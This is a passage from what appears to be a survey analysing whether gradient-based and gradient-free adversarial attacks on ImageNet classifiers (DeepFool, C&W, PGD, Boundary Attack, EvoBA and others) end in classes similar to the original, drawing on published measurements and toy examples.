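*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) makes the role of the loss easier to see because it offers two goals within one gradient-free method. The main version picks the rival class closest to overtaking the source class. It tests groups of pixels at the upper and lower limits of the budget, sets each group to whichever limit helps that rival more, and checks again which rival is closest before the next round. The alternative version only lowers the source class's score, regardless of which rival benefits, and Zhang and colleagues found it very effective.

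PGD also allows a choice of loss, and Ganeshan and colleagues found that it ended in lower-ranked classes with cross-entropy than with the margin loss. A gradient-free search that only lowers the source class's score might also end further from the original class, though it has less chance to if it stops at the first wrong label.

However, DeepSearch can continue after that point with an optional refinement stage, which shrinks the successful change and searches again within the smaller budget. The new search can find a different wrong class, probably one with a closer boundary.

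### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary attack keeps one or more altered copies of the image and improves them over many generations. Mutation makes random changes to a copy, recombination merges the changes from two copies, and selection keeps the copies with the best scores. Attacks differ in which of these steps they use.

Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021) leave out recombination in *EvoBA*. In the version they ran on ImageNet, the attack picks one pixel at random in each generation and makes several copies of the current image, each with a different random colour at that pixel. The copy with the lowest probability for the source class becomes the parent of the next generation. The attack returns the first copy that the model mislabels.

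Selection here uses only the source class's probability. The model returns the top class and its probability, so until the label changes, the attacker doesn't know which other class's probability is rising. Like cross-entropy, the attack therefore formally favors none of the other classes.

In practice, it still favours close rivals, for the same reason that the first cross-entropy gradient does. In the tabby example, again leaving aside the other 996 classes, raising tiger cat's logit by 1 cuts tabby's probability from 65% to 43%, while raising laptop's by 1 cuts it by less than 0.03 percentage points. A copy that has moved towards tiger cat will therefore beat one that has moved equally far towards laptop.

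The ImageNet results also suggest that the attack doesn't go far past the boundary. With 15 copies per generation, it fooled ResNet-50 on all 50 test images, using an average of 1,242 queries, or about 83 generations. The altered images differed from the originals in an average of 247 color values, or about 82 pixels. Each generation therefore changes about one more pixel, and the label flips in the last generation.

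Two features of EvoBA could still lead it to classes further from the original. The best new copy replaces its parent even if it scores worse, so the attack can keep changes that don't help. The attack can also set a pixel to any colour in the full range, so a single pixel can change drastically even though the image as a whole barely changes.

Recombination might make the resulting class less predictable. If one copy had moved towards tiger cat and another towards Egyptian cat, a merged copy would inherit part of each change, and selection between the two would again depend on score. Ilie and colleagues cannot test this with EvoBA, and they show resulting labels for only a few sample images.

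### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack works in the opposite direction, starting far from the original image and moving towards it. In the untargeted version, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) starts from an image of random noise and draws a new one if the model gives it the source label.

At each step, the attack first moves the image a short way in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original constant. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves the image slightly closer to the original and queries the model again. It keeps the new position only if the label remains wrong.

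The attack also adjusts its step size. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should produce a misclassified image. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them. It stops when it can no longer move closer to the original image.

The search accepts any wrong label at every step, so the image can pass through many wrong classes as it moves toward the original. It ends in whichever class it is in when it can't get any closer. If the search works perfectly, this will be the class with the nearest boundary.

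The distances suggest that search without gradients often stays near the original class. Brendel and colleagues compared attacks on 250 ImageNet images and three networks. Measured by the square root of their median squared distances, the Boundary Attack ended 12% to 24% farther from the original than DeepFool did, and closer than C&W on all three networks. In experiments by Mopuri and colleagues, DeepFool almost always swapped the top two classes. Since the Boundary Attack ends only slightly farther away, it could well end in the same class as DeepFool, although two boundaries at similar distances can belong to different classes.

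The targeted results show how much closer the nearest class is than an arbitrary one. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack ended 5.8 times as far from the original when it had to reach a randomly chosen class as when any wrong class would do. C&W ended 3.2 times as far. An attack that minimises distance is therefore unlikely to end in most classes. This doesn't prove that the nearest class is similar to the original, because the nearest of 999 boundaries would be closer than a random one even if distance had nothing to do with similarity.

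When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image, it settled into two different solutions at similar distances. They take this as a sign that the starting point matters little, which is fair if the aim is to measure distance. But they don't give the solutions' labels, so the two could lie in different classes, and chance would then decide which class the attack ends in.

Getting that close also takes many queries. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. If an attacker stops much earlier, the image may still be far from the original, possibly in the class of the starting image or in a class between the two.

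In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) tested the Boundary Attack with a limit of 15,000 queries. Each targeted attack began with a photograph of the target class and counted as successful if it ended within an L2 distance of 25.89 of the original image. The standard version succeeded on only 33% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

They then biased the random directions towards those they expected to work:

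- Smooth, cloud-like patterns called Perlin noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, raised the success rate to 57%.
- A mask that concentrated changes where the current image differed most from the original raised it to 44%.
- Gradients from a stand-in network, mixed into the random directions, raised it to 38%.

All three biases together reached 85%. The Perlin result shows that the $\sqrt{d}$ rule applies to uniformly random directions but not to every kind of undirected noise. In a separate test on small images from 200 classes, Brunner and colleagues only guessed random patterns, with 1,000 queries per image. With Perlin noise, the median distance at which they could change the label fell from 11.15 to 4.28.

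The stand-in gradients let an attack combine random search with gradient-following, and a weight $w$ controls how much of each sideways move comes from the gradient. At $w = 0$, the move is purely random, and at $w = 1$, it is equivalent to a step of PGD. If gradients led to unrelated classes and search led to similar ones, raising $w$ in an untargeted attack should gradually make the final classes less similar to the original. Brunner and colleagues didn't test this, since they chose the target classes.

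They do note that in an untargeted attack it can be easy to find another label that requires little change, such as Persian cat for Egyptian cat. This is a reason to expect search without gradients to stay near the original class, but Kurakin and colleagues had already raised the same concern about gradient attacks, and neither remark compares the two types of attack.

Brendel, Brunner and their colleagues don't report how often untargeted attacks on ImageNet end in each class, or how similar those classes are to the source. Ilie and colleagues give only their sample labels. The claim that these attacks end in similar classes is therefore based on how the algorithms work and the distances they reach.

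### Searching in fewer dimensions

Another argument that these attacks stay near the original class is based on how the altered images look. *Less is More* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that label-only attacks can find changes that resemble natural variation if they search in fewer dimensions.

Natural photographs occupy a very small part of the space of all possible images, and are assumed to lie on a lower-dimensional surface called the data manifold. Moving along this surface turns one plausible picture into another, for example by rotating an object. Under the boundary-tilting hypothesis, a network's decision boundary can separate the classes along the surface but lean so close to it that a small step off the surface crosses the boundary. An attack that adds unnatural, fine-grained noise takes such a step, while an attack that stays on the surface has to find a natural-looking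 picture that the network gets wrong.

If that is right, attacks that stay near the manifold should cause the sort of mistakes a network makes on ordinary photographs, which probably tend to involve similar classes. Garcia and colleagues argue the first point but do not test whether the mistakes involve similar classes.

Their explanation treats the attack as a chain, in which the manifold $M$ shapes the network's true gradients $G$, and the attacker forms estimates $\tilde{G}$ of those gradients. An estimate can't contain more information about the manifold than the gradient itself does:

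$$I(M;\tilde{G}) \leq I(M;G)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In a simple simulated dataset, they found more information per dimension when there were fewer dimensions, and they infer that a search in fewer dimensions could get better guidance from the model. This is suggestive at best, because the inequality only limits how much the attacker can learn, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee that the attacker learns more. The total information also grew with the number of dimensions, though less than proportionally.

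Garcia and colleagues modified HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, two label-only attacks that estimate gradients, to search over a coarse grid and then enlarge the resulting pattern to the size of the image. They also ran RayS, which searches without estimating gradients and starts with large blocks of pixels before moving to smaller ones.

They used two proxies for distance from the manifold. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the altered images as a group with the originals, using features from a separate network. LPIPS compares each altered image with its own original and tracks human judgements of similarity. On both measures, lower values mean the altered images are closer to the originals. The table gives results for a standard ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. The success score is averaged over the 25,000 queries, so attacks that succeed early score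 higher.

| Attack | Search grid | FID | LPIPS | Success score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Full image | 1.989 | 0.513 | 0.832 |
| HopSkipJump | 64 × 64 | 2.871 | 0.795 | 0.947 |
| HopSkipJump | 32 × 32 | 1.176 | 0.816 | 0.950 |
| HopSkipJump | 16 × 16 | 0.411 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| Sign-OPT | Full image | 0.087 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
| Sign-OPT | 16 × 16 | 0.002 | 0.179 | 0.133 |
| RayS | Coarse to fine | 0.445 | 0.851 | 1.000 |

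On the coarsest grid, HopSkipJump's FID fell by almost 80% and its success score rose. A 16 by 16 grid with three colours has 768 numbers. In a random subspace with that many dimensions, the shortest adversarial change would be about $\sqrt{150{,}528/768} = 14$ times as long as the shortest one overall. The higher success score suggests that coarse patterns are much better than a random subspace of the same size, which agrees with Brunner's results for Perlin noise.

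But the two measures gave conflicting results. LPIPS got worse when HopSkipJump used a coarser grid, although Garcia and colleagues note that the differences were within the spread between images. The 64 by 64 grid also gave a worse FID than the full image, so reducing the dimensions a little doesn't necessarily help.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that fewer dimensions bring the images closer to the manifold, regardless of the attack's design. But even on the full image, Sign-OPT had a far lower FID than HopSkipJump did on its coarsest grid. Sign-OPT also succeeded much less often, so its low FID may come mainly from images that needed little change.

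The results suggest that searching without gradients doesn't by itself bring images closer to the manifold. Garcia and colleagues attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images on a network trained to resist attacks. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's mostly gradient-based ensemble, had an FID of 0.072. HopSkipJump had 0.262 on the full image and fell below AutoAttack only when it searched on a coarse grid, reaching 0.035 at 8 by 8. RayS had 0.054, but it also starts its search coarsely.

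HopSkipJump on the full image came closer to the originals than AutoAttack, with an average LPIPS of 0.696 against 1.096. A gradient-based attack designed to keep LPIPS low had the lowest average, 0.387, though it was allowed larger changes to individual pixels. These averages also cover different images, since HopSkipJump succeeded on 24% of images and AutoAttack on 56%.

Garcia and colleagues did not run a gradient-based attack on the same coarse grid as a gradient-free one, which would have been a fairer test. Most of their evidence also comes from HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, which aren't strictly gradient-free.

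They don't report the resulting classes either. FID and LPIPS don't depend on the new label, and the manifold contains natural pictures of every class. An altered tabby could therefore score well on both whether the network classified it as a tiger cat or a laptop.

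## The case that the stopping point matters more than the gradient

Square Attack and DeepFool both stop at the first wrong label, although only DeepFool computes gradients. If both tend to end in nearby classes, the reason may be when they stop rather than the information they use about the model.

On this view, an attack that stops just across a decision boundary leaves the image where the source class still scores nearly as high as the new one. PGD would end further from the boundary because it keeps changing the image after crossing it.

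### DeepFool

DeepFool looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a classifier whose logits are linear in the image, because there the problem has an exact answer. Each rival class $k$ has a flat boundary with the source class, at a distance of

$$d_k = \frac{|m_k(x)|}{\|\nabla m_k(x)\|_2}$$

For each rival class, the attack computes the distance to the boundary by dividing the size of the margin by the length of the margin's gradient. It then moves the image straight toward the nearest boundary.

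A real network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool approximates them as flat at each step. It moves the image to the nearest approximate boundary, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this generally took fewer than three steps. The image can land exactly on the boundary, so they make the total change 2% larger to push it across.

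The runner-up has the smallest margin to close, but it isn't always the nearest class, because distance also depends on the length of the margin's gradient. In the tabby example, tiger cat has a margin of −0.8 and laptop has one of −8.0. DeepFool would move toward laptop if laptop's margin gradient were more than ten times as long as tiger cat's.

Similar classes tend to have shorter margin gradients, since changes that raise one logit also raise the other. In the earlier toy network, where all weight vectors have length 1, the gradients in feature space have lengths of 1.22 for tiger cat and 1.41 for laptop. Tiger cat's boundary is still much closer, at a distance of 0.65 compared with 5.66 for laptop, so the shorter gradient makes little difference.

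In experiments, too, attacks usually end in the runner-up class, as Mopuri and colleagues found. In some studies, the software may partly explain why the final class ranks so high. DeepFool needs a separate gradient for each class it considers, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of classes to test against among DeepFool's settings. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2019) considered only the ten most likely classes. With that setting, DeepFool always moves toward one of those ten, and it can end in a different class only if it crosses that class's boundary on the way.

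DeepFool moves toward the boundary it estimates to be closest to the current image, which doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, but its changes are still much smaller than FGSM's. On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average change of 0.19% of the image's L2 norm for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. They used one FGSM step size for all images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them. A step large enough to fool the harder images probably moved the easier ones well past the boundary.

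Going further doesn't always change the result, though. In the one ImageNet example they show, both attacks turned a whale into a turtle.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, combine the size of the change and the model's error in one quantity, which the attack then minimises by following its gradient. For a change $\delta$ to the image, it is

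$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta)$$

The first term keeps the change small, $f$ is a loss that falls as a wrong class gains on the source class, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. They define $f$ for a chosen target class. The untargeted version lets any rival count:

$$f(x') = \max\left(-\max_{k \neq s} m_k(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

If the confidence setting $\kappa$ is 0, the loss is positive while the source class scores highest and zero once any other class matches its score. Raising a wrong class's score further doesn't reduce the loss. Only the penalty on the size of the perturbation still matters, and it pulls the image back towards the original, so the attack settles at the boundary.

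A larger $\kappa$ requires the wrong class to lead by that amount, which pushes the image deeper into that class's region. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 0 for their main attacks. They propose using high-confidence images to test whether an attack on one network also fools another.

The choice of $c$ also affects how far the attack goes. If $c$ is too small, the image never leaves the source class, and if it is too large, the first steps reduce the loss without limiting the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest value that works.

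They also found that some losses make overshooting more likely. By their account, cross-entropy has a tiny gradient near the clean image, so the attack needs an enormous $c$ to start changing the image. The gradient grows rapidly as the image moves away, so the same $c$ then becomes far too large. On MNIST, with the easiest target for each image, the average L2 change was 2.46 with cross-entropy and 1.94 with the margin loss. Part of the difference between attacks with different losses may therefore come from where they stop.

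C&W probably also ends in the runner-up class in most cases, because the runner-up is the leading rival at the start. In Mopuri and colleagues' experiments, C&W pushed the source class down as little as DeepFool did.

A small change doesn't guarantee a nearby class, however. Carlini and Wagner report these average L2 changes for 1,000 images on the Inception v3 network:

| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target | Least likely class |
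|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 | – | – |

C&W used about as much change to reach a randomly chosen class as DeepFool used to reach any class. DeepFool usually ends in the runner-up class. Because other classes were often within the same distance, this must come from how it selects a boundary and when it stops.

The figure of 0.32 warrants some caution. Carlini and Wagner say they approximated the easiest target on ImageNet by trying 100 random classes. If this figure comes from that procedure, the runner-up was among the candidates for only about a tenth of the images. Brendel and colleagues also found the opposite order, with C&W ending farther from the original than DeepFool, so the comparison seems to depend on the settings.

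### One path, two classes

A small example shows how the stopping point alone can decide the class. Suppose that an image has only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both of which start at 0, and that there are two rival classes with these margins:

$$m_A = x_1 - 1 \qquad m_B = 2x_1 + x_2 - 3$$

At the start, the margins of classes A and B are −1 and −3, so A is the runner-up. The source class's boundary with A is at an L2 distance of 1, and its boundary with B is at $3/\sqrt{2^2+1^2}$, or about 1.34. DeepFool therefore moves to A's boundary at (1, 0), adds its 2% overshoot, and ends at (1.02, 0), in class A.

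An attack that continues in the same direction gets a different label:

| $x_1$ (with $x_2 = 0$) | Margin of A | Margin of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.2 | Source |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | A |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | B |

B starts further behind than A, but its margin grows twice as fast. B overtakes the source class at 1.5, and the label stays A until B overtakes A at 2.

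The plain cross-entropy gradient leads along almost the same path. If the source class's logit is fixed at 0, the model gives A a probability of 26% and B a probability of 3.5% at the start, and the gradient's $x_1$ component is about nine times its $x_2$ component. An attacker who follows this first gradient in a straight line reaches A when $x_1$ passes 1 and, without changing direction, reaches B when $x_1$ passes about 1.8.

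C&W's confidence setting can have the same effect. The image must move $1+\kappa$ for A to lead the source class by $\kappa$, and $(3+\kappa)/\sqrt{5}$ for B to do so. A is closer at $\kappa = 0$, but B is closer once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.62. At $\kappa = 1$, for example, the distances are 2 for A and 1.79 for B, so the smallest sufficient change ends in B.

FGSM also ends in B. Both components of the gradient are positive, so FGSM raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount. A step of 1.5 takes the image to (1.5, 1.5), where A's margin is 0.5 and B's is 1.5. A shorter step wouldn't have ended in A. Along this diagonal, both margins reach zero at (1, 1) and B's grows three times as fast from there, so any FGSM step long enough to change the label ends in B.

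FGSM's result therefore comes from its direction, which follows from how it measures the size of a change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a version of DeepFool for the L-infinity norm, where the distance to a boundary is the size of the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values in the margin's gradient. This distance is 1 for both A (1/1) and B (3/3), so the boundary that was nearest in the L2 norm is only tied for nearest in L-infinity.

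A search that stops at the first change of class usually ends in A. The boundaries of the source region meet at the corner (1, 1). A path that leaves the region below this corner enters A, and one that leaves above it enters B. About 65% of random straight directions that reach a boundary reach A first.

A search that selects steps the way Square Attack does should reach A more often. When its steps are small, it keeps the ones that raise $x_1$, because A is the strongest rival and A's margin depends only on $x_1$. It ends in B only if $x_2$ drifts above 1 before $x_1$ does.

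### How far six attacks move the logits

If stopping rules matter on real networks, attacks that stop early should leave different traces from attacks that carry on, whether or not they use gradients. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It compares Square Attack on ImageNet networks with five gradient-based attacks: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, C&W and APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size.

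His measure relies on these networks being linear in a small region around almost every image. There, each logit is a weighted sum of the image's 150,528 numbers, plus a constant. The knowledge matrix has a row for each of the 1,000 classes, which lists the terms that add up to that class's logit. It has a column for each number in the image and one more for the constants.

Armenta then compares the clean image with the attacked one. Let $d_\Psi$ be the L2 distance between their logits, and let $d_M$ be the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the matrix entries. He calls the squared ratio of the two the coherence:

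$$\text{coherence} = \left(\frac{d_\Psi}{d_M}\right)^2$$

Suppose one class's logit is the sum of two terms, 2 and 3. If an attack changes them to 4 and 1, the logit is still 5 and the coherence is 0. If it raises only the first term to 4, the coherence is 1, as it is when an attack changes a single number in an image within one linear region. If it raises both terms by 2, the coherence is 2. A low value means the terms changed a lot but most of the changes cancelled out.

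The table gives the median coherence on each network. Armenta ran each attack on 200 images per network and kept between 110 and 200 of them, dropping mainly those whose logits hadn't changed.

| Attack | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Square Attack | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 0.228 | 0.083 |
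| C&W | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| FGSM | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.093 | 0.453 | 0.191 |
| PGD | 0.100 | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.338 | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| APGD | 0.113 | 0.192 | 0.228 | 0.229 | 1.28 | 0.837 |

DeepFool, C&W and Square Attack have the three lowest values on every network, PGD and APGD have the two highest, and FGSM is in between. Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings agree and equals 1 when they are identical, is 0.92 across the six networks.

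Armenta attributes the grouping to how far each attack goes past the decision boundary. DeepFool, C&W and Square Attack stop around the point where the label changes, so they barely move the logits, while PGD and APGD continue to the limit of their budget. The measurements partly support this. On a logarithmic scale, the distance between the logits varied 1.8 to 2.9 times as widely across attacks as the change in the matrix. Ranking the attacks by logit distance alone also gave slightly better agreement between networks, with a W of 0.97.

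Square Attack, the only attack that doesn't use gradients, falls in the same group as two that do. If access to gradients were the main influence on how far an attack pushes the logits, as the common account holds, Square Attack should stand apart from the other five. The size of the budget can't explain the whole pattern either. FGSM, PGD and APGD all had a budget of 8/255, but their coherence differed by a factor of three to four on ResNet-152.

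Parts of the grouping are less certain. On a larger set of images, the coherence ranking was more consistent across three networks (0.97) than the logit ranking (0.82), so the distance the logits move can't be the whole explanation. FGSM also couldn't be reliably separated from the three attacks that stop early when ResNet-152 was tested on the larger set. The medians in the table include images on which the attack failed. When Armenta removed these images for three attacks on VGG, the median ratio of $d_M$ to $d_\Psi$ fell by 12% to 39%, but the groups stayed the same.

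The logit distance is also an imperfect measure of how far an image has gone past a boundary, because it covers all 1,000 logits but the label depends only on the largest. If an attack raised every logit by 1, the distance would be about 32, but no margin would change. Li and colleagues applied PGD to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that it usually raised the average logit, so some of PGD's large movement could have no effect on which class leads.

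Another difficulty is that attacks with different stopping rules also tend to use different losses. C&W and Square Attack use margin losses, while standard PGD uses cross-entropy. Armenta used a different loss for APGD on AlexNet and VGG than on the other four networks, and APGD fell in the same group as PGD on all six. This is only weak evidence that the loss isn't responsible, because he changed other settings at the same time.

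The study does not measure which classes the attacks end in. A tabby misclassified as a tiger cat and one misclassified as a laptop could have the same coherence, and the logits could change a lot while the image stays in the first wrong class. The results support the claim that stopping rules affect how far attacks go, but the claim that this changes the final class needs other evidence.

### How much of the source class is left

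As a defense, Li and colleagues trained a small network to recover an attacked image's original label from its 1,000 logits, without seeing the image. They tested it on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images and four gradient-based attacks.

To find out which logits the correction network relied on, Li and colleagues calculated how strongly its output for the true class responded to each one, compared with its average output. For images attacked with DeepFool, the true class's logit always mattered most. They attribute this to DeepFool's design, which moves the image just across the nearest boundary, so the true class should still have a high score.

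They infer the high score from the correction network and don't report the logits, but the inference agrees with the ranks Mopuri and colleagues measured after DeepFool.

For PGD, by contrast, the most useful logit was often the one for "manhole cover", even for images unrelated to manholes. C&W fell between PGD and DeepFool but was closer to DeepFool, and its most useful logit was usually that of the true class.

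Li and colleagues also tested whether a network trained on one attack could recover the original labels of images altered by another. The table shows the percentage of labels it recovered.

| Attack on the image | Trained on PGD | Trained on DeepFool | Trained on C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepFool | 54.5 | 76.1 | 73.5 |
| C&W | 10.3 | 19.2 | 66.8 |

The network trained on DeepFool recovered none of the PGD images. It may have learned to pick the source class from near the top of the ranking, and PGD pushes that class far down. The network trained on C&W did almost as well on DeepFool images as the one trained on DeepFool, which suggests that the two minimum-distance attacks leave similar logits. But the network trained on DeepFool recovered only 19.2% of C&W images, so the similarity is limited.

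Every attack had gradient access, so that can't explain these differences. The stopping rule might, but Li and colleagues emphasise the norm. DeepFool and C&W keep the L2 change small, while PGD has an L-infinity budget, here 16/255. Armenta's results are some evidence against the norm explanation, because Square Attack usually has an L-infinity budget too, and it grouped with DeepFool and C&W.

Li and colleagues remark that the label after an attack is often completely unrelated to the original, but they do not report how often this happened or how often each attack ended in a similar class. A high score for the source class shows that the attack stopped near the edge of that class's region, which may border many other classes.

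### Equal stopping rules, different boundaries

This last point could also support the gradient view. Two attacks that both stop at the first wrong label might still cross different boundaries, because they approach the edge of the source region from different directions. If gradients affect the direction, they could affect the class an attack ends in even when the stopping rules are identical.

In the two-number example, attacks can end in different classes even if they all stop as soon as the label changes. DeepFool ends in A, FGSM moves diagonally and ends in B, and a random straight direction that reaches a boundary ends in B about 35% of the time. DeepFool and FGSM both use gradients, so their results differ here because of how each attack turns the gradient into a direction.

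Experiments on ImageNet networks also show that an attack's direction can matter more than its stopping point. Ganeshan and colleagues found that FDA, which disrupts the network's internal signals, ended in far lower-ranked classes than PGD did with the same budget and number of steps. Doubling PGD's limits, which they tried on a different network, had a much smaller effect.

This seriously weakens any claim that the stopping point always matters more. But it doesn't support the common account either, because FDA and PGD both use gradients.

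For ordinary PGD, the stopping view is still plausible. On a clean image, the cross-entropy gradient usually points mostly towards the runner-up class, so PGD may well cross the same boundary as DeepFool first and change class again later. If so, the first wrong class in a PGD run should match DeepFool's result more often than the last one does. If the first and last wrong classes differ from DeepFool's equally often, stopping PGD earlier would not make the two attacks agree more often, and the difference would have to come from the direction PGD took.

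## The case that similar classes attract both kinds of attack

The class an attack ends in may depend less on the attack's direction and stopping point than on which classes the network places close together. If a network separates tabbies from tiger cats by a few faint differences in their coats, almost any disturbance could make it confuse them. On this view, gradient-based and gradient-free attacks should mostly end in the same classes, the ones closest to the original class.

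Kurakin and colleagues used similar reasoning when they designed the least-likely-class attack, which was meant to avoid merely swapping one breed of sled dog for another. They thought that raising the model's error was good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the classes are few and very distinct, but not for ImageNet. Their attack takes the same small steps as BIM, but towards the least likely class, which in a well-trained network is usually very different from the source class, so a dog might be classified as an airplane.

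The sled dogs were an illustration, not a measurement. Ozbulak and colleagues later counted how often attacks on ImageNet end in similar classes.

### Where transferred attacks end

Ozbulak and colleagues used seven networks: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, a newer design that splits the image into patches. They kept the 19,025 ImageNet validation images (38% of the full set) that all seven classified correctly. They altered these images with PGD or C&W to fool one network, then checked whether the altered images also fooled the others. This gave 289,244 successful transfers, 173,549 from PGD and 115,695 from C&W.

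In 59.6% of these transfers, the resulting class was among the top three predictions for the clean image, and in 71.1% it was among the top five. The source class ranks first, so the top three include only two wrong classes and the top five only four. Picking a wrong class uniformly at random would give 0.2% and 0.4%.

The paper reports 215,717 top-five cases, or about 71%, but that count is 74.6% of the total. The count is probably wrong, because the separate rates for PGD (71.5%) and C&W (70.5%) average out to 71.1%. Either percentage is far above chance.

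Many of the resulting classes were also related in meaning to the source class. The table compares how often altered images stayed in their WordNet group with how often they would have if every wrong class had been equally likely.

| Group | Classes | Stayed in group | Expected if drawn evenly | Ended in clean top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
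| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Musical instrument | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% | 74.1% |
| Garment | 24 | 23.4% | 2.3% | 70.7% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Canines stayed in their group most often, which fits the dog-breed swaps that Mopuri and colleagues saw under PGD. But felines stayed in their group 43 times as often as they would if every class were equally likely, compared with 12 times for birds and 6.6 times for canines. The large number of dog breeds therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

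Mechanisms are only an apparent exception. They stayed in their group barely more often than chance, but nearly two thirds of them ended in one of the network's top five classes for the clean image. These classes were close for the network even though WordNet puts them in different groups. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) rejects WordNet distance as a basis for grouping classes because classes that look alike are often far apart in the hierarchy, and very different ones can be close. It groups classes by appearance as well as meaning, and one of its groups combines crabs with scorpions.

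The main limit of Ozbulak's study is that the attacks targeted a chosen class on one network, while the labels came from another. A transfer counted as untargeted only if the second network's label was neither the source class nor the target class. For example, an attack might alter an image of a tabby to make ResNet-50 label it "pier", and VGG-16 might then label the altered image "tiger cat".

This is good evidence that images an attacker pushes toward other classes end up in neighbouring ones instead. It is only indirect evidence about an untargeted attack on the network whose gradients the attacker follows, because that attack can adjust its direction to the network's boundaries at every step. Leaving out images that reached the target class also removes some that ended in distant classes, but probably not many, since targeted attacks rarely transfer.

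The stopping rule is another problem. Ozbulak and colleagues checked after each step whether the image had fooled the networks, and stopped the attack when it had or when the steps ran out. PGD normally runs for all its steps, but here it sometimes stopped early. Its close agreement with C&W could come from this shared rule as well as from the arrangement of classes.

Some images also count many more times than others in the pooled figures. Source images averaged about 15 successful transfers each, while canine images averaged 21. An image that is already near a boundary is probably easier to transfer, and its runner-up class is probably easier to reach, so these figures may overstate how often a typical image ends in a similar class.

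### Comparison with ordinary mistakes

If the arrangement of classes decides which class an attack ends in, attacked images should end in much the same classes as images that a network gets wrong without any attack. Those ordinary mistakes tend to fall in classes similar to the right one. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on 253 ImageNet classes that fall into ten broad groups. A network trained to name only the group was right 96.5% of the time, while one trained to name the exact class was right 71.2% of the time. If the second network confused groups as rarely as the first, about seven in eight of its mistakes stayed within the right group.

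*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares mistakes on unchanged images with those caused by untargeted PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. The attacked images were more likely to end in another class within the same broad group than in a class outside it. PGD pushed images into a different group no more often than the classifier misplaced them there when they were unchanged.

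In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) measured the distance more finely. They used iNaturalist-H, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. The distance between two species is the number of levels up to their closest shared ancestor, so two species of the same genus are at distance 1, and an animal and a plant are at distance 7. They trained their network, a ResNet-18, to resist attacks.

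The network classified 29.6% of clean images correctly, and its mistakes had an average distance of 3.25. PGD with 50 steps cut accuracy to 11.1%, but the average distance was still 3.25. Judging by the sizes of the branches, picking the wrong species uniformly at random would give an average of roughly 5.6.

The attack added mistakes on 18.6% of the images, and their average severity was nearly the same as that of the network's own mistakes. Most of the images in the overall average were already misclassified before the attack, which could hide a change. But the attack added enough new mistakes that they must average between about 3.2 and 3.3 for the overall average to stay at 3.25 after rounding.

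The number of steps did not affect the distance either. Increasing the steps from 5 to 100 reduced the accuracy from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the average distance stayed at 3.25. This is some evidence against the idea that an attack ends in more distant classes because it keeps going, although the test varied only the steps, not the budget.

Jeanneret and colleagues then changed the attack's objective. In one version, they took the highest logit in each branch of the tree and raised the model's error on the branch instead of the species. Changing the prediction to a closely related species no longer helps this attack, because both species belong to the same branch. When the attack succeeded, it ended in classes 0.86 to 1.67 levels more distant than PGD's, but it fooled the model on fewer images.

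Another version left distant species out of the loss. When the loss included only species from the source's own phylum or kingdom, the attack lowered accuracy slightly more than ordinary PGD did, by less than 0.1 percentage points. The most distant species seem to contribute almost nothing to an ordinary PGD attack.

### Hard class pairs

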